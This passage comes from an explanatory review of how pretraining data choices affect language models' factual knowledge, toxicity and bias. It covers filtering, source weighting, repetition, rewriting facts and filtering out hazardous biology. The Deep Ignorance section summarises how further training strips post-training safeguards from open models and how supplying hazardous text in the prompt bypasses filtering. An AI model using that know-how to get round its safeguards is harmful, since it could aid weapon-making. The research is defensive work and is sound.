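The projection extends a trend from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. The two methods also agree less than they seem to, because they imply models of very different sizes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 10³⁰ operations, the method that assumes four passes over the data implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while the one that assumes 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes. The projection also applies only to RefinedWeb's rules, so it can't be used to predict when unfiltered text would overtake text selected by a classifier such as DCLM's.

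### How much of the relevant text is wrong

A lower loss on web text doesn't always mean more accurate answers, and Mohri and colleagues expect false text to be an exception to their result. They write that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. Their argument for unfiltered text therefore also depends on such errors being rare, which they checked briefly on four subjects from MMLU.

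For each question, they found Common Crawl pages with matching keywords and asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each page supported the correct answer, contradicted it, or did neither. The first two columns give the average number of pages.

| Subject | Supporting | Refuting | Supporting share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 94% |
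| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 92% |

If these shares are accurate, p is at least 0.92 on average. A filter with r = 0.5 would raise the share of right text in medical genetics from 92% to 96%, and a filter with r = 2 would lower it to 86%. In subjects like this, developers have more to lose from filters that remove right pages than to gain from filters that remove wrong ones.

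But the researchers picked favourable subjects. The keywords are very rare, and people who write about medical genetics probably know their subject better than people who write about dog years know theirs. The results could be very different for popular myths, health advice or recent politics. Even when most pages are right on average, most can be wrong on a single question. The labels also come from one model, and its errors could matter a lot because so few pages refute the answer. Most of the pages it examined neither supported nor refuted the answer.

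Mohri and colleagues call their study very brief and say that models trained on the full crawl probably learn inaccuracies in some rare cases. They say the most harmful text would be false content that looks identical to high-quality text. The article on dog years is an example, and quality filters would keep it. Their sample ends before 2023, so we can learn little from it about the large amount of model-written text that has appeared since, much of which is fluent whether or not it is true.

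### Filtering with limited computation

The case for filtering is still strong for anyone training a model today. In the largest of Li and colleagues' standard comparisons, developers start with 15.7 trillion tokens of web text but have enough compute to train on only 276 billion, so more than 98% of the text goes unused with or without filtering. Filtering lets them choose which 2% the model learns from, without adding training time. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the filtered datasets had too little text, so the models had to train on the same text repeatedly.

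In *TBDFILTERING*, a study at Google, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens, either drawn at random from a web collection or selected by a filter. Their method groups similar documents, has a language model rate a sample from each group, and splits any group that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. With equal computation, models trained on the filtered text scored significantly better on average across eight tests. The rating instructions were the same as FineWeb-Edu's, so this filter doesn't check whether pages are true either.

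These findings are compatible with the results of Mohri and colleagues, who also expect filtering to remain important while computation is the bottleneck. They cite earlier work on models of images and text which found that the best filter becomes less strict as the computing budget grows. FineWeb-Edu's filter can already be loosened. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering its cut-off from 3 to 2 increases the collection from 1.3 trillion to 5.4 trillion tokens. The lower cut-off would readmit the longer version of the dog owner's post if it scored a 2, and would also keep the false article.

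## How giving some sources more weight improves factual knowledge

Models learn a fact better the more often it appears in training, so a developer can also change which facts a model learns well by giving some sources more weight, without adding or removing pages.

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of encyclopedia text and 99 billion tokens of general web text, and can afford to train on 100 billion tokens. If the encyclopedia gets its natural weight of 1%, the model sees everything once. If it gets 20%, the model goes through the encyclopedia 20 times and sees about 81% of the web text. The number of times a model sees a fact is

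exposures = Σₛ nₛ · wₛ · T / Dₛ

where nₛ is the number of times source s mentions the fact, wₛ is the source's weight, Dₛ is its size in tokens, and T is the number of tokens in the whole training run. The first three rows of the table give exposures, and the brackets give the mentions in the encyclopedia and on the web.

| | Weight 1% | Weight 5% | Weight 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France (20; 10,000) | 10,020 | 9,696 | 8,481 |
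| Birthplace of a minor painter (1; 2) | 3.0 | 6.9 | 21.6 |
| Opening year of a village café (0; 3) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Share of text about dog years that is right | 41% | 46% | 60% |

Giving some sources more weight helps the model most with the fact about the painter. At the highest weight, the model sees the capital of France 15% less often, which should make no difference, and the fact about the café becomes slightly harder to learn.

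The last row assumes that two encyclopedia articles get dog years right, as do 40 of the 100 web pages on the subject. Giving the encyclopedia more weight then has the same effect as a filter that removes a larger share of the wrong text than of the right text. But if both articles repeated the myth, the same increase in the encyclopedia's weight from 1% to 20% would lower the share of right text on dog years from 39% to 27%. Giving a source more weight helps only where that source is more accurate than the text it displaces.

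### How developers choose the weights

The oldest method is for developers to set the weights by their own judgement. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the collected text but about 3% of the text used in training. Training went through Wikipedia a little over three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. OpenAI chose these weights because it considered some sources better than others, but it was judging whole sources rather than the individual claims in them.

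Such judgements can be wrong. When Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books and similar sources to several selections of Common Crawl pages, the additions improved the weaker selections but lowered the average score of the best one.

A second method is to train small models on different mixtures, then train the large model on the mixture that worked best. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora and found that, in about 80% of comparisons, the corpus that worked better for models with 150 million parameters also worked better for models with 1 billion.

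However, a small trial model might show no benefit from giving a source more weight, even when the same weight would greatly help a large model learn facts. In experiments that mixed invented biographies with other text, a model memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up less than a critical proportion of the mix, even after long training, and memorised them quickly above it. The critical proportion depended on the model's size. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) explains that the mixing ratio changes how much a model can reduce its loss per unit of capacity, so the best use of that capacity can shift abruptly.

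The developer also has to decide how to score the trial models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on a model trained mainly for Russian speakers, compared rankings of training runs by loss with rankings by average benchmark score. The agreement was only 42% when the loss came from held-out training documents, but 93% when it came from selected benchmark data. Yandex was choosing training settings, but the same problem applies to choosing source weights. A developer who scores mixtures on benchmark text instead will favour sources that resemble the benchmark.

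Algorithms can also set the weights during training. *DoReMi* (2023), by Xie, Pham and colleagues, works in three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on some starting mixture.
2. Train a second small model. At each step, compare its loss on every source with the reference model's loss, and raise the weights of the sources where it is furthest behind.
3. Average the weights over that run and use them to train the large model.

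Leaving out some smoothing, the update multiplies each source's weight by exp(η · excess) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here η sets the step size, and the excess is the second model's loss minus the reference model's, or zero if that is negative. For two sources at 50% each, with excesses of 0.3 and 0.1 nats and η = 1, the new weights are 55% and 45%. Subtracting the reference loss keeps text that is unpredictable for any model, such as a list of random numbers, from gaining weight, because its loss is high but its excess is zero.

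Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to decide how much weight to give each source in The Pile when training a model with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the default weights, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The method raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and lowered Wikipedia's from 9% to 7%, whereas OpenAI had shifted weight in the opposite direction by hand. The method favors text that a model can still learn to predict better, which could include a forum full of myths.

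### What repetition costs

Giving an encyclopedia more weight helps only up to a point, because the model ends up training on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on new text. After that, each pass helps less, and eventually another pass adds nothing.

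Heavy repetition can also harm a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a corpus 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training run, and kept the other 90% unique. A model with 800 million parameters then did no better than a model half its size, probably because it used capacity to memorise the repeated text word for word.

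Well-known facts can also suppress a model's recall of related but less common ones, an effect called "knowledge overshadowing" in earlier work that Smith and colleagues cite.

A model may need to see a fact hundreds of times to store it properly, but a text is worth repeating only a few times. Developers can reduce the number of facts the model has to store, or present the same facts in new wording.

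### When the text holds more facts than the model

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when a model's training text holds more information than its parameters can store, the model recalls fewer facts than it has room for.

A birth date takes about 16 bits, so a model with room for 16 million bits could store a million dates completely. If it is trained on two million equally frequent dates, it could store one million of them in full, or 8 of the 16 bits of every date. Both options lower the training loss by the same amount, so the loss does not favour learning whole facts over half-learning more of them. But a model that stores whole dates answers half of the questions correctly, while one that stores half of each date only narrows it to about 256 possibilities and gets nearly all of the questions wrong.

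The shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. The frequency of facts on the web roughly follows a power law, so a few appear extremely often and most hardly at all. Further repeats of a fact the model has already learned add almost nothing, but they use up training steps that could have repeated a rarer fact.

Ye and colleagues therefore select training text to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies, using only the training loss. The loss on a fact shows how well the model has learned it, so the method needs no list of important facts and no outside judge. According to the summary for general readers in *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and gives more emphasis to rarer facts that the model can learn.

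On partly artificial data with facts that no pattern could predict, data selection raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. The team then trained GPT2-Small, a model with 110 million parameters, from scratch on a version of Wikipedia with its facts marked up. With selection, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts as with ordinary training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

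That comparison overstates the method's strength. If a 1.3-fold gain equals the benefit of having about ten times as many parameters, the larger model gained very little from its size and was probably far below its own capacity. Capacity was around 2 bits per parameter in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and about 2.2 in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) when all parameters are counted. The 1.3-fold gain for the same small model is the better measure. Nobody knows yet whether it would hold for a model a thousand times larger trained on the open web, where most text is not a list of facts.

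### Which facts get left out

Selection drops facts that the model would struggle to learn anyway, so a small model loses little. A 110-million-parameter model, for example, could not remember every footballer's place of birth. But a larger model trained on the same pruned corpus would miss facts it could have stored. The dropped facts also tend to be about obscure people and places, so selection makes a model more reliable about subjects it already covered fairly well. For other subjects, the model still needs to use retrieval or answer "I don't know".

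Selecting by loss can also fail where sources disagree. Suppose most pages say a dog year equals seven human years. Once a model has learned this, the sentence has a low loss, and a page that says "the first year is more like fifteen" has a high one. A method that drops facts whose loss stays high could drop the correction and keep the myth. It might also drop scattered errors such as misprinted dates, which would help. Ye and colleagues select for facts the model can retain, and false claims were not the problem in the text they used for their experiments.

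### Junk text and source labels

Text without useful facts can also reduce how much a model learns from text that has them. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies of invented people with seven times as much "junk", biographies of so many other invented people that no model could learn them. The useful biographies appeared 100 times each, with or without the junk. The table compares how much useful knowledge the model stored in each case.

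| Training text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 5% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 33% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 67% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 50% |

Junk reduced the stored knowledge 20-fold. Ten times as many exposures recovered most of it, but also required ten times as much training.

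The last row shows a remedy that takes little work. Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might start every Wikipedia article with the site's address. They did not tell the model what the token meant. The model learned to store the facts that followed it, because those facts came up again in training and storing them lowered its loss. With the token, the reduction was twofold instead of twentyfold.

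A label like this changes how much the model learns from each exposure without changing the number of exposures. It adds one token per document, and web archives already record every page's address. But in this experiment the label marks text whose facts recur, and that would also describe a propaganda site that repeats the same few claims in every article.

Larger models trained on real text also benefit from labels, though less. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of the training run, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would work on questions without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched a normally trained one while using 33% less data, and models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters improved. Starting the prompt with an invented address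 that sounded like a quiz site also improved answers to general-knowledge questions, which suggests that the model had linked addresses to kinds of writing.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that only web addresses sped up training among the labels they tested. Web addresses improved test results only with longer prompts, and quality scores and topics gave no clear benefit. In *Beyond URLs*, later in 2025, Fan and other colleagues found that more finely graded quality labels could also help. These studies mostly measured training speed and average test scores. They don't show that labels restore factual knowledge on the scale that Allen-Zhu and Li saw.

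### Choosing text that resembles a test

Some methods select text that resembles the questions a model will be asked, rather than text of high general quality. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes one that runs example questions from a benchmark through an existing model and records which of the model's internal units respond most strongly. It does the same for web pages and keeps the 20% of pages whose patterns overlap most with those of the examples. An older method, BETR, instead compares the model's overall numerical summaries of the texts.

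The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen in different ways. These are the scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge:

| Selection | Aimed at TriviaQA alone | Aimed at six tests at once |
|---|---|---|
| BETR | 20.2% | 11.6% |
| Neuron patterns | 22.3% | 19.2% |

Random selection scored 15.6%, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which does not target any particular test, scored 20.1%. Text chosen for its likeness to trivia questions produced the best trivia score. But a model has to serve many purposes, and when the selection was spread over six tests, neither method beat the classifier on TriviaQA. The examples came from the tests' training questions, and the researchers removed overlaps with the test questions, so copied answers probably don't explain the result. More likely, the chosen pages cover the subjects that quiz writers like. Selecting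 text for its likeness to a benchmark could raise accuracy on similar questions but leave it unchanged, or lower it, on others.

### Finding the missing pages

Yandex started by looking at the facts its models got wrong. A smaller model with search answered short factual questions much better than a larger model without it, so the answers were evidently online. The question was whether the training corpus lacked those pages or the model had been trained on them and failed to learn the facts.

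The team retrieved useful pages for the benchmark questions, confirmed that training on them raised scores, and looked for them in the corpus. Of the top five pages per question, 35% had survived into the final training text. Filters meant to improve the text had discarded another 24%, more than a third of the missing pages, and the remaining 41% had never been in the raw collection. The team used these pages only for diagnosis. Building the corpus from them would have tailored the training data to the benchmark.

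They then doubled the raw collection and rebuilt the filter for factual pages. They used a large language model to label several hundred thousand documents and trained two classifiers on the labels, one with half a billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The classifiers were similarly accurate but ranked pages quite differently. Pages that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent gains, and the smaller one rejected some of these pages.

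Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken over 200,000 hours of processor time, so Yandex arranged the classifiers in a cascade. Faster models first discard pages that are very unlikely to be useful, and the larger one is run on only the remaining 5% or so. The cascade kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation. It selects pages dense with useful facts. An encyclopedia page is also more likely than most pages to be right, but no stage of the cascade checks a page's claims against evidence.

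### Saying the same thing in several ways

The team also tried to help models learn more from each page by rewriting it. In one example, the original passage states that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and that the city remained Russia's capital until 1918. One rewrite has a riverboat guide describe these two facts, another imitates a medieval chronicle, and a third presents the facts as questions and answers.

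In short training runs, the researchers compared these forms on encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to an internal test. Training on the original pages repeatedly gave a score of 59.5%, and the other mixtures changed it as follows:

| Training text | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | +0.1 |
| Rewrites only | +2.3 |
| Original pages and questions | +3.2 |
| Original pages and rewrites | +4.6 |
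| Original pages, questions and rewrites | +6.9 |

A variety of forms evidently helped more than any single form, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with differently worded biographies suggest it would. Several other kinds of rewriting looked useful in small tests, but their benefits were no longer statistically significant in larger runs or when combined, so the team dropped them.

Rewording also has a drawback when a model's capacity is limited. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes training small models on the same invented facts written both as biographies and as questions with answers. The two formats competed for capacity, and the models reached almost 100% accuracy on the questions while their accuracy on the biographies suffered. So a model can store a fact separately for each format instead of storing it once and using it in both.

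### Why the longer runs disappointed

Yandex first used rewritten text in a comparatively short update to an existing model. The text made up 5–10% of the training tokens, and in a short experiment it raised the score on HardMultiQA, the company's harder test of factual knowledge in Russian, by about 6 points.

The company then trained a new model from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens. To prepare, it had added the factual pages and their rewrites to a much larger corpus, but the expected gains didn't come. Some of the longer runs scored lower than the shorter ones. The corpus still contained all the facts, but each made up a smaller share of the training text. Repeating the data more times did not solve the problem.

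Rewriting much more of the factual text finally helped. The team extended the rewriting from a few encyclopedias and a knowledge base to the wider collection of factual web pages, and had the resources to cover about 30% of them. This raised the HardMultiQA score by about 3 points in a short training run. A longer run that combined all the improvements to the corpus gained about 5 points. Yandex attributes most of the final model's gains on factual questions to rewriting and to better collection and filtering of pages.

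The cleanest evidence comes from two training runs with the same design and 2 trillion tokens each. The run on the new corpus scored 56.1% on HardMultiQA, compared with 51.2% for the other run, and had higher scores on every other reported test. This comparison can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of better selection, because the new corpus included both.

Yandex's finished model has 80 billion parameters and scores 67.9% on HardMultiQA, compared with 65.4% for a DeepSeek model more than three times its size. On English trivia it scores 79.0%, below both the DeepSeek model's 89.4% and the 84.0% of Yandex's previous model, which was also much larger. A company building an assistant for Russian speakers may well accept that trade-off, but the model gained most on the kinds of facts its developers had looked for and tested.

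### Starting from single facts

A language model that rewrites a page decides for itself what to keep. It will probably mention that a prize exists and leave out who won it in 1987. To prevent this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, had a model extract individual facts before any rewriting. Their system, built at Tencent, works in three steps:

1. It goes through an article's paragraphs, lists and tables and extracts each fact together with the passage that supports it.
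2. It checks each fact against that passage and discards those without support.
3. It writes new text that has to include the fact, in the form of a summary, a paraphrase, a continuation or a question with its answer.

The system extracted 312.7 million facts from 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles. In a sample, the generated text covered 85.1% of the facts in its sources, compared with 73.0% for WRAP and 77.0% for Nemotron-CC, two methods that rewrite whole passages. The gap was widest for articles with at least 100 facts, where the system covered 82.5%, WRAP 61.2% and Nemotron-CC 66.5%.

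The team then trained existing models on another 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The table gives the models' scores on SimpleQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

| Text | SimpleQA, 7 billion parameters | PopQA, 7 billion | SimpleQA, 32 billion | PopQA, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 3.6% | 23.1% | 5.9% | 29.2% |
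| WRAP | 4.0% | 25.7% | 7.1% | 32.5% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.0% | 26.4% | 6.8% | 33.0% |
| AFCS | 5.6% | 29.8% | 9.1% | 37.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from obscure subjects. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.1% to 38.2% on subjects whose pages get at most 100 views a month, but slipped from 50.6% to 49.9% on those with more than 10,000. A method that gives rare facts more weight should help most with obscure subjects, but over 90% of the SimpleQA questions were still answered incorrectly.

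Practice with the test format is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, though it could explain some of it because question-and-answer text looks like the tests. With questions alone, the PopQA score was 27.0%, and adding the other three forms raised it to 29.8%.

In another comparison, Wang and colleagues dropped half of the facts and wrote more questions about the rest, and the PopQA score fell from 27.0% to 24.8%. *Cram Less to Fit More* found that dropping facts helps, but both results can be right. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model has about 45 bits for each of the 312.7 million facts, nearly three times what a birth date needs. The facts would probably fit, so dropping half of them only removed them from training. Ye and colleagues studied models that had too little room.

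Yandex's long runs do not settle whether gains like these persist in a full pretraining run. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by replacing 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a later training stage with their text. The PopQA score rose from 23.2% to 26.1%. The average score on twelve general tests rose by about a point, though scores on five of them fell.

### How errors enter generated text

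Each of these steps can turn true text into false text. When Wang and colleagues checked 500 articles themselves, 94.1% of the extracted facts were right. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 18 million of its facts are wrong. The same language model extracts the facts, checks them and writes the new text, so the check may miss the model's own misreadings. Leaving out the check hardly changed the test results, lowering the PopQA score from 29.80% to 29.77%. But these tests count right answers to a fixed set of questions, so they would miss most of the new false claims a model had learned.

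Generated questions can also be paired with answers that are true but don't fit. Yandex gives the example of a Russian query that could mean how many eggs crows lay, how long they sit on them, or when they breed. The generated answer gave the number of eggs. After training on such text, the model gave the number of eggs when asked about the time. Many generated answers about people's ages also included their birth dates, which could lead a model to reply with a year of birth when asked for an age.

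A method that rewrites a source faithfully will copy its errors into every version. The original passage about Saint Petersburg says that the city "remained" the capital until 1918, which implies that it had been the capital since its founding in 1703, but the court moved there only in 1712. The chronicle version drops this implication and says outright that the city became the capital, but two of the other rewrites repeat the wording exactly. Wang and colleagues say that they do no fact-checking beyond Wikipedia's own editing and the comparison with the source.

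An error in a source text does more harm when the text is rewritten many times than when it appears on one page, because the rewrites all give the same wrong answer, and repeating an answer in many styles is close to the best way to teach it to a model. For example, rewriting "How Old Is Your Dog?" as a news item, a dialogue and a quiz would make it easier for a model to learn the false rule that one dog year equals seven human years. However, a developer who generates twenty texts from one fact has to check only that fact, and so could check it far more carefully than anyone can check the web.

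## How data selection changes behaviour besides accuracy

Choosing training text for its facts also changes how a model behaves. Adding novels to the corpus may make the model swear more, and deleting every insult may make it worse at recognising insults.

### Removing toxic text

Researchers call text "toxic" if it is insulting, threatening, obscene or sexually explicit. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing toxic text from C4, the filtered web corpus. They scored every page with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). To make each version of the corpus, they removed the pages above a chosen cut-off, and they then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They trained 28 models in all, some of them to test quality filters, different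 sources and the age of the text.

They measured toxic generation by having each base model continue a set of prompts and scoring the continuations with the same classifier. For toxicity identification, they trained each model further on labelled examples and tested whether it could pick out hateful or biased text. They also tested question answering on subjects unrelated to toxicity. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

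| Pages removed | Share of C4 left | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation, but the resulting model was the worst at identifying toxicity. Someone building a tool to moderate comments would do better with the model in the last row, whose filter removed the least toxic pages. The loss in question answering may be partly due to having less text, since the strictest filter deleted 39% of the corpus. Each model was trained only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

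The quality filter in this study, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia and books, had the unexpected side effect of raising toxic generation by 7–11%. Books may be part of the reason, because they are well edited but contain a lot of strong language and sex. Leaving books out of The Pile, a collection with 22 sources, lowered toxic generation by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. Books can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the highest-quality pages from C4 also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

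The effect of quality filtering on question answering also depended on the subject. The mildest quality filter improved scores by about 6% on biomedical and academic questions and lowered them by 2.2% on questions about books. Longpre and colleagues conclude that no single filter suits every purpose and that developers should choose one based on what they want the model to do.

Later work qualifies two other conclusions that Longpre and colleagues reached. Quality filters raise test scores when computation is limited, but they did not for the large, long-trained models that Mohri and colleagues studied. Longpre and colleagues also advised developers to include as many sources as possible, but adding other sources to the best selection of web pages did not help in the DCLM experiments.

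### Adding toxic text on purpose

These measurements of toxic generation come from base models, but most people use models that have had post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove later. The researchers trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text.

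Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which uses probes like those researchers have used to look for truth in a model's activations. The probe finds a direction that separates toxic from harmless text, and the software pushes the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. Another was DPO, a common form of preference training. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from a test called ToxiGen.

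| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it (the clean model), but it was less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering was more useful because it raised the loss only to 2.65 and still left the model less toxic than any treated version of the clean model. Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text, but it still worked better than on the clean model.

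Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so their directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

where vᵢ and vⱼ are vectors of length 1 that point in the directions of the two concepts. If Eᵢ is 0, steering along vᵢ leaves every other concept alone. If it is close to 1, steering changes at least one other concept almost as much. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training text were more entangled than the others, and became less so as the team added more examples of them. A model trained only on clean text may therefore have a blurred concept of toxicity that is hard to suppress without side effects.

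The evidence for this in the language models is indirect. Probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The models were also small, and those given 4chan posts were trained on more text in total, which could account for a little of their advantage. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right proportion by experiment. They tested only toxicity, so it doesn't follow that adding myths to a corpus would make a model easier to correct.

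### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep the bad text and mark it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in a sample of The Pile. They put one special token before each acceptable sentence and a different one before each of the others, then pretrained a model on this marked text. To generate text, they started the model with the token for acceptable sentences. These tokens mark the quality of each sentence rather than the source of the document.

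Suppose 5% of the sentences in a corpus are bad, and 40% of the bad ones contain a certain insult that never appears in the good ones. An ordinary model learns to produce the insult in 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, of its sentences. A model trained on sentences labelled with a "good" or "bad" token learns two separate frequencies, 40% after "bad" and 0% after "good". It should hardly ever produce the insult when the text starts with the "good" token.

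With models of 124 million parameters, labelling reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also made models less likely to produce personal information and badly formatted computer code. Filtering reduced unwanted text nearly as well as labelling, and worked better for code formatting, but in the personal information and code experiments it damaged the models' general abilities more than any other method. Models trained with labels did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests.

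Models trained on labelled text withstood deliberate attempts to provoke them far better than ordinary models did, but they were not safe against them. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that produced bad output. Over ten rounds, the output of the label-trained models kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off.

Later results are mixed. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results in PaLM 2 by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text. Li and colleagues tested two other kinds of label, a numerical toxicity score and a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. On the ToxiGen prompts, these lowered the toxicity score of the model's output from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 respectively. On a second set of prompts, they barely lowered it, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

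None of these experiments used labels for whether text was true or false, although Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things models wrongly imitate. A classifier can usually recognise an insult from the sentence alone, but someone would have to check the claim that "one dog year equals seven human years" to label it correctly.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers filter out accurate text so that the model won't learn the information in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on such subjects.

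The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for a list of terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 relevant documents. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The second stage used a classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

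O'Brien and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore used two harder versions. The first left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and the second had the model judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They lost no measurable ability on tests of other subjects and common sense, though the team warns that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

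The knowledge removed by filtering was hard to add back. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and this often undoes protections added in post-training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best post-training methods could resist. An attacker could train for longer, but would need good text, and the original collection of questions and documents, which also covers other subjects, cost over $200,000 to produce.

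But the filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An assistant with web search could find such text itself. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on the forbidden subject, prevented models from using the abstracts. However, no combination of protections worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the abstract.

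The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping it would displace anything the model later learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and in many cases the models' scores went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rewriting the documents one by one produced errors that didn't fit together into a consistent false account. That would match Krestnikov's finding that scattered errors compete less well with the truth than a single false rule.

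Deciding what to remove is harder when the same facts have both good and bad uses, as in much of virology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty but still argues that filtering is safer than relying on today's post-training protections. It suggests that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

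### Whose writing filters remove

Filters remove some groups' writing more often than others'. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and colleagues, tested the kind of quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 on texts that included articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter tended to score writing from wealthier postcodes higher. Its scores did not follow factual accuracy or literary acclaim, according to a summary by Longpre and colleagues. A filter like this can therefore keep an incorrect report from a rich district while discarding a correct one from a poor district.

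Researchers who studied the same corpus have drawn opposite conclusions about filtering. Longpre and colleagues report that Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that filtered C4 contained little English from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria, and recommended against filtering. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found that C4 still contained a good deal of hate speech and sexually explicit text, and recommended more filtering. Both findings can be true, since a filter can miss abuse while also removing harmless text.

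Perspective API, which is used to filter toxic text, wrongly marks some neutral text as toxic, and its scores reflect the values of the people who labelled its training examples. Welbl and colleagues warned in 2021 that removing toxic text can make a model worse at predicting the writing of under-represented groups. Even if the model never insults those users, it may understand them less well.

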